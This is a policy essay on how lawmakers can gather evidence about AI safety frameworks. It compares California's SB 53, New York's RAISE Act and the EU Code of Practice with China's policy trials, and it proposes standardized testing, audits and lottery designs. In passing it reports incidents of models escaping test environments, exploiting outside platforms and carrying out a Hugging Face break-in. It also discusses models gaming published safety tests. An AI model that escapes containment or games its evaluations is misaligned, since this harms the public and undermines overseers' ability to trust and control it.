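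By 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Four months earlier, the public had known of a handful. Models may well have misbehaved more often as they became more capable, but companies were also looking harder and disclosing more, and nobody has published the figures needed to separate these explanations. The announcement includes a recommendation to expand incident reporting. If California widens its definition of an incident, the number reported will probably jump in the first year even if the models behave as before.

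## What governments have learned from trials, here and elsewhere

Governments often try a policy in a few places before deciding whether to extend it to everyone. China has done this on a very large scale since 1980, and economists have studied how well its government learned from the trials. Their findings help us judge what lawmakers could learn from AI developers' frameworks.

### China's trials since 1980

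China's central government has tried most of its major reforms in selected provinces, cities or counties before adopting them nationwide. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected nearly every government document from 1980 to 2020 that mentioned such trial sites. They identified 633 experiments from 19,812 documents, started by 98 ministries and commissions, on subjects from carbon trading to crop insurance. The average trial lasted a little over two years. The government extended about 54 percent of the policies to the whole country and quietly let most of the others lapse.

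The commission that oversees many of these trials says the sites should be "fairly representative" of the country. Wang and Yang tested this by comparing economic output per person at the sites and elsewhere in the year before each trial. The sites were richer in 80.7 percent of the trials. In about half of all trials, the gap was too large to be explained by chance.

Simpler trials were at least as skewed towards rich places as complicated ones, so the skew is hard to justify on the grounds that richer places may be better at running complicated trials. The skew was also greater when the government had not yet planned a national rollout, which is when it had the most to learn. Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the skew to officials' careers and connections. Officials who took part in a successful trial were more likely to be promoted, and a ministry gave a province 28.8 percent more trials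 after someone who had worked in that province became minister. Trials that accepted volunteers were less representative than those where the central government chose the sites.

Local officials also spent more on a policy while it was on trial. Wang and Yang sorted county budgets into six categories, such as agriculture and infrastructure. For each trial, they compared the county's spending in the relevant category with its other spending, and with spending in the same category in counties that had no trial. Each trial raised spending in its category by about 5 percent, and by more where officials had better prospects of promotion. When a policy went national, the counties that had not taken part in the trial did not raise their spending in this way. The trials had therefore tested each policy with extra money that most counties would not provide.

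The central government did not fully correct for any of this. It was more likely to extend policies that had been tried in richer places or in places that were lucky during the trial. For example, Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and how much they earn depends partly on terrain and national interest rates, which have nothing to do with whether a crop insurance scheme works. If a windfall from these factors doubled a county's land revenue during a trial, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

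After rollout, the policies' effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller than at the trial sites. A policy that added 1 percentage point to growth during its trial would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere.

One reform let counties deal directly with their province, bypassing the level of government in between. The first counties to try it were richer than average, and richer counties grew faster under it. Poorer counties joined later, and their economies did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out across the country. The government stopped the trial in 2015 without extending the reform. The journal version, Wang and Yang (2025), keeps the main findings that trial sites were richer and saw extra effort, and that the government did not fully allow for this.

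### Keen volunteers under observation

Until 2026, American developers wrote their frameworks voluntarily, and companies that volunteer early seem to differ from those that join later. The first companies to sign the White House commitments, for example, had the best record of keeping them. The best evidence that a developer can afford filters against biological weapons comes from Anthropic, which had promised such safeguards before anyone else and had the money to build them.

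Costs that are reasonable for one company may not be for another. If running the filters takes a team costing $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 4 percent for one that earns $500 million. The Chinese county reform suggests that lawmakers would learn more from poorer or less willing companies. But AI developers that adopted frameworks later more often left out the demanding parts, so nobody knows how they would have coped with those parts.

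Developers probably also try harder while people are watching. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in 2025 with close help from AISI. A law could require every developer to have equally strong safeguards, but AISI could hardly give each of them as much help. Staff may also work harder on a policy that their own company has staked its reputation on than on a rule from a legislature. But a reluctant company may do more under a rule backed by fines than under a voluntary policy.

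Like the Chinese government, lawmakers could mistake a developer's good luck for the success of its safety policy. A developer whose revenue is growing quickly can hire security staff and accept losing some customers to an overcautious filter. Anthropic concluded in late 2024 that a company could follow such a policy and stay competitive, but it had only tried this during a boom in AI investment. In a slump, a measure that a company could afford during the boom might be the first thing it cuts.

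### Where the comparison with China fails

Lawmakers don't have to generalise as far as Chinese officials did, because AI laws apply mostly to the kind of company that ran the trials. California's law requires a framework only from developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and most of the companies it is likely to cover already had one. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier draft to address opponents' concerns. The change also made large companies' experience a better guide to what the law would cost.

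Developers' motives are more mixed than those of Chinese officials, who gained if a trial looked like a success. A developer that wants its rivals bound by the same rule gains by showing that a measure is affordable, while one that fears a costly rule gains by showing that the measure is impractical, or by never trying it. Developers' reports about feasibility could therefore be biased in either direction, and lawmakers can't correct for this just by discounting optimistic claims.

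A more serious difference is that safety frameworks have no outcome to measure. Wang and Yang could calculate that effects shrank by 74 percent because they could observe economic growth in every county, whether or not it had taken part. A lawmaker may suspect that frameworks protect less well at reluctant companies than at keen ones, but has no figure for how much less.

China's ministries also decided what to try, wrote the guidelines and stopped the trials that disappointed them, whereas nobody has had the authority to declare a developer's framework a failure. Even biased trials may be better than none, and Wang and Yang do not claim that China would have done better without its trials. They also cite research finding that the American states that lead in adopting new policies are much more representative than China's trial sites.

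### What became law

California's first attempt at a law, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, would have gone well beyond making companies follow their own frameworks. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill that replaced SB 1047, quotes his objection that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

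Newsom then commissioned a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise the state. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended making developers more open about their risks and safeguards, partly because they know far more about their models than anyone else does. It gave the example of tobacco companies, which had hidden their own research on smoking and cancer. On 29 September 2025, just over two years after Anthropic published its first safety policy, Newsom signed SB 53, which follows some of the group's recommendations.

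SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it makes sure staff carry this out. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The Seoul commitments had called for companies to explain their changes, and California made this a legal duty.

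The law does not set companies' thresholds or specify which safeguards they should use. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first stricter than California's law but is now nearly the same. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, reports that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and copied California's requirements for a framework. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

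The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but leaves the details to a Code of Practice that companies can choose to sign. The Code covers more kinds of risk than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the Code with the state bills.

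| Feature | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published framework | Required | Required, with contents copied from California | Signatories commit to one, and may publish a shortened version |
| Capability thresholds | Each developer defines its own | Each developer defines its own | Each developer defines its own levels of risk |
| Safeguards | Each developer describes its own | Each developer describes its own | Signatories commit to reducing risks and securing their models |
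| Outside evaluation | The developer discloses how far it used any | The developer discloses how far it used any | Required, unless a similar model is already considered safe or no suitable experts are available |

California's law requires developers' frameworks to cover the four parts that METR found were already most common. It leaves out the two rarest, which are conditions for halting development and efforts to avoid underestimating a model in tests.

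### Results, feasibility or acceptance

Legislators had almost no evidence about results when they made these choices. Newsom signed SB 53 more than two months before AISI published its first summary of how well safeguards resisted attack, and about ten months before FAR.AI compared four named developers. New York's amendments also came before that comparison.

They did have evidence that a large developer could write and publish a framework, because about a dozen companies had done so. It was less certain that a company could comply fully with a demanding one. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* is suitably cautious in describing much of SB 53 as a codification of practices that major companies "already claim to follow".

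It is hard to separate feasibility from acceptance, because companies tend to adopt the measures that they find practical. The changes to SB 53 on its way through the legislature help, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the reason for them. Legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, they:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
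- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- limited some categories of reportable incident to cases that cause actual harm
- made developers' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential

None of these changes resulted from a trial in which the measure had failed. The committee's explanation suggests that the reason was acceptance, at least for the audits.

CSIS found the same pattern in a wider comparison of nine sets of rules up to June 2026: six state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. The strictest approaches failed to gain support, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Bills also became more alike as they advanced. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with New York and Massachusetts moving quickly towards it once it existed.

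California's SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody found out whether its shutdown requirement was workable or its audits useful. Its defeat shows what a governor was willing to sign in 2024. CSIS describes the states as laboratories trying out different approaches, but SB 1047 is hard to count as one of their experiments in regulation.

The pattern also has an important exception in Illinois, which enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that legislators had modelled it on the California and New York laws. But it also requires annual independent audits, and it passed with broad support, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. By then at least one major developer had come to support such audits. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026),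 published in June, proposes requiring them annually for all large developers under federal law. Illinois therefore shows that states can go further than California, but not that they can do so when the whole industry opposes it.

### Prudence or an industry template

Those who see the laws as prudent can point to how often the frameworks have changed. Anthropic, for example, has repeatedly reworded its threshold for AI research and has given up its fixed buffer. If California had written either into law, developers would now be bound by a rule that Anthropic itself had abandoned. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues more generally that transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

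A transparency law can also produce the evidence that a later, stricter law would need. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". The law bans developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks, which should make published claims more reliable than when frameworks were voluntary.

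The less flattering account is that the companies supplied the template and nobody tried an alternative. Anthropic's policy helped shape the Seoul commitments, and the American laws then required much the same kind of document. Anthropic published its proposal for legislators while they were debating the state bills, and it was the only frontier developer the Assembly committee named as a supporter of SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Caitlin Andrews) reported similar pressure in New York.

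CSIS offers a milder explanation, that governments and companies developed these ideas together. Many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in each debate, and one Stanford researcher helped write both the California report and part of the EU Code. The agreement between jurisdictions is therefore weaker evidence, as is agreement between frameworks that share an outline.

But the industry did not simply write SB 53. In September 2025, two business groups still opposed it and three more opposed it unless legislators amended it further, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The bill also added a legal duty for companies to follow their frameworks, which they had published without any threat of a fine for breaking them.

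Prudence explains fairly well why legislators left the thresholds open, but industry resistance better explains the loss of the audits. Without more evidence, any particular threshold written into law would have been a guess. Audits would have supplied some of that evidence, so the lack of it was a poor reason to drop them. It was reasonable to worry that there were too few competent auditors, and CSIS warns that legal duties could discourage independent evaluators. But California's audits would not have begun until 2030, which left more than four years to train people.

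New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases is a harder case. Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). "Unreasonable risk" is vague, but legislators removed the duty instead of defining the term. At the time, they could also have argued that no leading developer had shown it could hold back a major model and stay in business. That argument is weaker now, because Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted organisations in April 2026 over its ability to find security flaws, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra five months later.

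Requiring a framework but leaving its contents to the company makes companies more likely to do what their frameworks say, but it also gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Suppose Alder, the invented company with the strict framework, promises twenty kinds of test and carries out nineteen, while Birch promises five and carries out all five. Alder has broken California's law, even though it did almost four times as much testing as Birch, which has complied.

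### Different laws for the same companies

The three state laws differ, but their effects will be hard to compare because the largest developers will probably fall under all of them. Illinois requires audits, while California does not. New York gives developers 72 hours to report most serious incidents, California gives them 15 days, and only New York's regulator has broad power to add requirements. If OpenAI's auditors find a weakness because of the Illinois law, OpenAI will presumably fix it everywhere, so a comparison with California won't show what would have happened without the audit. Wang and Yang could compare Chinese counties because a county that was not a trial site mostly carried on as before.

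Congress may also end these differences before anyone has learned much from them. OpenAI wants a federal law that builds on the three state laws and then overrides state rules on the same risks. It calls this "reverse federalism" because the states develop a common approach and Congress then adopts it. In July, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for frameworks, audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Congress has moved slowly, though. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

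In Callander and Harstad's tournament, the central government chooses a policy after seeing which experiments succeeded. If Congress acts soon, it will have to choose before there are any results, because California's law has been in force for less than a year and New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

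## What evidence would count and how to get it

A regulator considering whether to require a measure has to answer several questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer do it? | Records from several developers that tried it, including small or reluctant ones | Yes for filters, regular testing and short pauses, but mostly from large, willing companies |
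| What does it cost? | Figures for staff, computing power, delays and lost customers, in the same form from each company | Hardly any; companies tend to give adjectives |
| Does the test detect the capability? | Results of the quick test next to those of a slow, realistic trial of the same model | Partly in cybersecurity; trials in biology are few and ambiguous |
| Does the safeguard hold? | Attacks by one team, with one budget, on every developer's models, at regular intervals | For a few models, on single dates |
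| Does the governance rule change decisions? | A record of every release decision before and after the rule, including warnings that executives overruled | Almost none; outsiders know of a few cases |
| Does catastrophic risk fall? | Counts of catastrophes over thousands of developer-years, or evidence about each step that could lead to one | No useful count; some evidence about the steps |

Better testing and record-keeping could answer much of the first five questions within a few years. Nobody can answer the last one directly, because even decades without a catastrophe would be compatible with very different levels of risk. The best substitute is to combine what testers learn about capabilities, safeguards and decisions with an explicit estimate of how often people will try to cause a catastrophe.

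*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) similarly distinguishes a framework's effectiveness (whether it would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it) from the company's adherence to it. For effectiveness, it ranks experiments and case studies above agreement among experts, who may be biased, but acknowledges that scientific evidence will often not exist yet.

### The same tests for everyone

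The most obvious improvement is for one body to test every developer's models in the same way. FAR.AI's comparison of four models suggests that this is practical on a small scale. For the results to be useful in judging policies, the body would need to repeat the tests on fixed dates and name the developers.

It should also attack an older model again in each round, because attackers improve too. Suppose a team needs 10 hours to break a 2026 model and, a year later, 10 hours to break its successor. If the team's new methods now break the 2026 model in 2 hours, the newer safeguards take five times as long to break with the same methods, an improvement that the two 10-hour results alone would not show.

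A test can be flawed even if every developer takes it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it "remains notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A flawed test given to every developer may still rank them roughly correctly, but all of them could pass and be unsafe.

It is also hard to find a body that is independent of both companies and politicians. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors that companies choose. This overlooks government testers such as the UK's AISI, but it is fair about most outside reviews. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in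 used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers charge for their models, which OpenAI paid for. If a round of tests cost that much per developer, testing twelve developers twice a year would cost roughly $10 million annually. A government could easily afford this, but few nonprofits could.

Government money brings a different problem, because a testing body that answers to politicians might go easy on companies they favour or hard on companies they dislike. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, is supposed to work independently, but its officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund assessors, which is one way to make testers more independent of whoever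 pays them.

### Predictions before results

Outsiders learn more from a test if the developer has committed beforehand to a prediction and to what it will do if the result is bad. It could write, for example, that it expects attackers to need at least 20 hours to break the safeguards on its next model, and that it will delay the release if they need fewer than 10. If it files both statements with a regulator before testing starts, it can't adjust the standard to fit the result.

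Gupta and colleagues designed their study of weapons planning along these lines. They argue that even a controlled trial is hard to interpret unless researchers set the threshold in advance. They also separate preliminary warning signs from confirmed findings, so an alarming early score leads to a closer look before anyone declares that a threshold has been crossed.

Developers could also attach probabilities to predictions about less serious events, such as whether outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within a month of release. Suppose a company makes 40 unrelated predictions of trouble and gives each a 10 percent chance. About 4 should come true. If 12 do, the company has been overconfident or very unlucky, because accurate probabilities would produce 12 or more less than once in 2,000 times. Regulators would have good reason to discount its estimates of rarer and more serious events.

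### Change logs that apply both versions

California already requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. An informative change log entry would give the old wording, the new wording and the observation that prompted the change. It would also report how the company's latest model would have fared under each version.

The last item is close to a counterfactual because it applies the old and new versions of a policy to the same model at the same company. If the model passes under both, the change has made no practical difference yet. If the old version would have required a delay and the new one doesn't, readers can see what the company gained by changing the policy. A developer could keep making this comparison for a year after each revision, which would take some staff time.

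The comparison shows only what the old text required, and a company might not have followed it. But it would help distinguish a rule that a company dropped because it was badly designed from one it dropped because following it was about to become expensive.

### When developers adopt a safeguard at different dates

Developers often adopt the same safeguard months or years apart. Researchers can then use those that haven't adopted it yet as a comparison group for those that have, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

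In an invented example, one body makes 100 standard attacks every six months on the models of each of three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and counts how many succeed. Alder switches on a new filter between the first and second rounds, Birch switches on the same filter between the second and third, and Cedar never does.

| Successful attacks out of 100 | First round | Second round | Third round |
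|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (filter from the second round) | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Birch (filter from the third round) | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| Cedar (no filter) | 60 | 55 | 50 |

Between the first two rounds, the count falls by 20 at Alder and by 5 each at Birch and Cedar. If Alder would have improved by 5 anyway, the filter stopped the other 15. Between the second and third rounds, the count falls by 20 at Birch and by 5 at Cedar, so the estimated effect of the filter is again 15. The method compares changes, so it doesn't matter that Cedar started with weaker safeguards. The second estimate makes the first more believable, since an unrelated change at Alder could explain only the first.

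Both estimates assume parallel trends, meaning that without the filter, Alder and Birch would have improved as much as the others did. Suppose that in the month each of them switched on the filter, it also retrained its model to refuse more requests, and that the retraining alone stopped 10 attacks. The filter then stopped only 5. The table would look the same, and the two estimates would still agree, but both would be too high.

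More rounds of testing before the filter was added would show whether the companies had been improving at the same pace, but not whether something else changed at the same time as the filter. This is a serious problem for studying safety frameworks because an if-then commitment calls for a new safeguard when a new model becomes more dangerous, so the model and the safeguard tend to change together. The best way to rule this out is to attack the same model with the filter on and off, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's model.

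Researchers should also compare new adopters of a safeguard with companies that have not adopted it, rather than with earlier adopters. Suppose Alder's count falls by 15 between the second and third rounds, instead of by 5, because its staff get better at tuning the filter. Researchers who compared Birch with Alder over those months would conclude that Birch's filter stopped 5 attacks, when it stopped 15. Testing has to start before a safeguard becomes standard, because after that there will be no companies without it to use for comparison.

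### Reviewers and minor rules by lottery

A lottery avoids most of these problems, because chance decides who gets which treatment. A lottery would be hard to defend for safeguards against mass killing, but much easier to defend for assigning reviewers.

Many reviewers are about to start work. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and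 board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Illinois law now requires yearly audits, though Bramwell, in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), objects that the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

Auditors have a reason to please the company that hires them. A regulator could instead approve a pool of auditors and randomly assign one to each company each year. If some auditors found more problems than others wherever they went, the regulator would learn that they were stricter and could adjust for this when comparing developers. Sending a second auditor to a few randomly chosen companies would show how often two competent auditors agree.

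Economists tried something similar with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. In the trial, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment alone contributed.

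Regulators could also use lotteries to test minor rules about how companies make decisions. For each model update, a company could draw lots to decide whether safety staff write their recommendation before or after they learn the planned launch date, or whether executives must answer each warning in writing. Nobody knows which options lead to better decisions, and none of them removes a protection, so the company could try them and see whether the rule changed anything.

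### What only a regulator can see

Companies are unlikely to publish lists of the times their executives overruled safety staff, but a law could require them to give these lists to a regulator in confidence. With lists from every developer, the regulator could count how often executives released a model against their safety staff's advice, and see whether this became rarer after a company began to require board approval. It could publish the totals without naming any model. The regulator could use the same access to collect cost data in a common format.

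Banks already accept far closer supervision than anything frontier AI developers face. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that US regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter, and that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Examiners of AI developers would depend less on what managers chose to show them if employees could safely report problems. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models favoured whistleblower protections and legal safe harbours for outsiders who test models.

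When evidence is confidential, other researchers can't check the regulator's conclusions. Statistical agencies deal with a similar problem by letting approved academics analyse tax records under strict secrecy. AI regulators could do the same with records of safety decisions.

### Whether it is right to vary protection

Doctors may assign patients to treatments at random when experts are unsure which treatment is better and the patients consent. No regulator should run a trial that withholds a promising safeguard against biological weapons, because it would meet neither condition. Most experts would expect the model without the safeguard to be more dangerous, and the people at risk would include millions who had never heard of the trial.

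Several of the designs above avoid the problem. Testers can switch a safeguard off in a closed environment, where the public cannot use the model. A regulator can require a common minimum of every developer and vary only what developers add to it. A lottery can decide who reviews a developer without affecting how well that developer protects its models.

Phasing in a new rule is a harder case. If there are only enough qualified auditors for four companies a year, some companies have to wait, and drawing lots for the order is at least as fair as any other method. It also lets researchers compare companies already under the rule with those still waiting, without the companies having chosen when to start. But if every company could comply at once, delaying the rule for some would expose people to risk in order to collect data. A regulator could justify that delay for a reporting format, but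 hardly ever for a safeguard.

However, FAR.AI's comparison showed that protection already varies a great deal. The public is exposed to this variation but learns little from it. Measuring it properly would put nobody at additional risk, so there is good reason to begin with tests and records before considering changes to what companies do.

### Gaming, secrecy, small numbers and speed

Once a company must pass a test to sell its product, it will train for the test. Testers can limit this by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often. They can also measure the gaming. If a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests on a published list but only 80 percent of new ones of the same kind, the published score is no longer a reliable measure of how often the model refuses such requests.

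Secret questions don't help with dangers that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers also tend to look for failures they can already imagine. Unscripted attacks by people outside the usual circle of testers would reduce this weakness but not remove it.

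Developers also have good reason to keep some results secret, since a full account of a jailbreak could help others repeat it. A testing body could publish how long an attack took, how serious it was and how quickly the developer fixed the flaw, and share the method only with the developer and other testers. Outsiders would then have to trust the body's account, so its independence from companies and politicians would matter even more.

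The small number of developers makes it hard to detect a policy's effect by comparing companies, but researchers can get a larger sample by comparing model updates. Suppose a new review rule raises the share of updates in which reviewers catch a serious flaw from 20 to 40 percent. If six developers follow the rule, six don't, and each has one update under review, the standard error of the difference is about 26 percentage points, more than the whole effect. If each of the twelve developers instead releases twelve updates over two years, and a lottery assigns half of all the updates to the rule, there are 72 updates on each side. The standard error falls to about 7 points, and researchers would probably detect the effect. Since every company contributes updates to both sides, differences between companies also largely cancel out.

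Assigning rules by lottery works only for rules that a company can apply to one update and not the next. It can't fix the problems with comparing whole frameworks. Staff who get used to a good rule may also follow it on updates where the lottery didn't assign it.

Small studies can also mislead when they find no significant effect. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND trial in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using only internet search and others also using a language model. The difference in the plans' viability was not significant (p = 0.64), meaning that a difference at least as large would arise 64 percent of the time if the model had no effect. With so few teams, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers also tested models from the summer of 2023, so the result is about much weaker systems than today's.

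Models will keep changing faster than slow studies can finish. Researchers can adapt by studying things that outlast a single model, such as a review procedure, a reporting rule or a filtering method. They can also run the same series of tests on each new model, so that every release adds to the data. But if only a year-long laboratory trial can measure a danger, the results will probably arrive too late to guide that model's release.

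### Antitrust and the September lawsuit

Developers could create better comparisons by agreeing who will try which safeguard and sharing the results, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying customers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the proposed class.

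The alleged agreement took place mostly in public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies voiced agreement the same day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, writes that the suit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

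On that reasoning, most of the designs in this section look fairly safe. A developer that lets a public body test its models, files its predictions with a regulator or explains its own policy changes isn't agreeing on anything with a competitor. The risk is greater when companies decide among themselves who will delay a release or hold back a feature so researchers can compare the results. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* concludes that a government or private body has to act as an intermediary, because companies risk breaking antitrust law when they share safety information directly.

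Amodei wanted the government to mediate or "at least enable" discussions between developers, with a limited waiver for certain conversations about safety rather than a general exemption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, because they could use the exemption to collude.

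Hawley's worry should be taken seriously, because companies that discuss how much testing is reasonable could agree to do very little, and a waiver would then protect that agreement. A waiver would carry much less of this risk if it covered only the exchange of test results and descriptions of attacks, with a government official present and a public record afterwards.

Even a lawsuit that fails may reduce the evidence available. In their case against the companies, the plaintiffs used the employees' candid account of competitive pressure, and lawyers may now advise companies to say less about why they changed a safety policy or delayed a model. A useful change log needs those explanations. Confidential reports to a regulator would be less exposed than public essays, but a court could probably still order their disclosure.

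### Competing private overseers

Dean Ball's 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a market in oversight. A government commission would license several private organisations, each writing its own safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) over harm that users cause by misusing their models. They would lose this protection if they behaved recklessly or deceitfully.

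The protection would not cover harm from a company's own use of a model. Ball's example is a model that escapes from its test environment and defrauds people, so the proposal would apparently have left OpenAI open to claims over the Hugging Face break-in.

Ball wants different approaches to go "into trial and competition with one another", so the proposal is more deliberately experimental than the present arrangements. Each overseer's standard would be a definite policy to test, and yearly audits would show whether companies followed it. If several companies shared an overseer, it would be easier to separate the effect of its rules from the character of one company. Lawmakers could later set targets, such as a maximum number of incidents that damage property or injure people.

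Developers would choose their own overseers, however. Careful companies might prefer strict overseers and careless companies lenient ones, so a comparison of the overseers' records would be confounded in the same way as a comparison of Alder with Birch. Dividing twelve developers among three overseers would also give researchers only three sets of rules to compare. A government could assign overseers by lot, but that would end the competition for clients that Ball expects to keep rules cheap and simple.

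To deter lenient oversight, Ball proposes that the commission be able to revoke the licence of an overseer that negligently ignores violations. Every company that overseer certified would then lose protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax overseers. But the commission might hesitate to punish several large companies for one overseer's failure, and the threat works only if companies believe it. The evidence that led to a revocation might also come from a serious disaster, in which case the standard's weakness would be discovered only after the harm was done.

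Protection from lawsuits might deprive the public of evidence, since courts can force companies to disclose documents. Ball answers that nearly all tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts establish few facts. That is reasonable about trials, but companies may still disclose a lot to the other side before they settle.

California considered a version of outside verification with more public control. An earlier draft of a bill, SB 813, provided for a state commission and for audits that would check a model against state law or an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly's analysis. Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission and the instructions to develop state standards. They also clarified that developers do not have to use a verifier, according to a letter from BSA, a software industry group that welcomed the changes. Governor Newsom signed the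 bill on 9 September together with AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)).

California will license verifiers without requiring anyone to hire them. Developers that expect to do well are the most likely to volunteer, so their results will be a poor guide to the rest of the industry. An auditor who checks compliance with state law will largely be checking each company against the framework it wrote for itself. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

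### Approval before release

Carpenter and Ezell examine a much stronger arrangement they call approval regulation, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A regulator requires a company to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Because the company needs permission, it has a reason to test more than it otherwise would and to follow the regulator's methods. It also wants a good reputation with the regulator because its next product will need approval too.

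Such a regulator would be better placed than anyone today to learn whether tests detect capabilities and safeguards hold, because every developer would have to submit results in the same form, including those for models that failed. A regulator with a veto would have all the results for models that companies shelve, hardly any of which are public.

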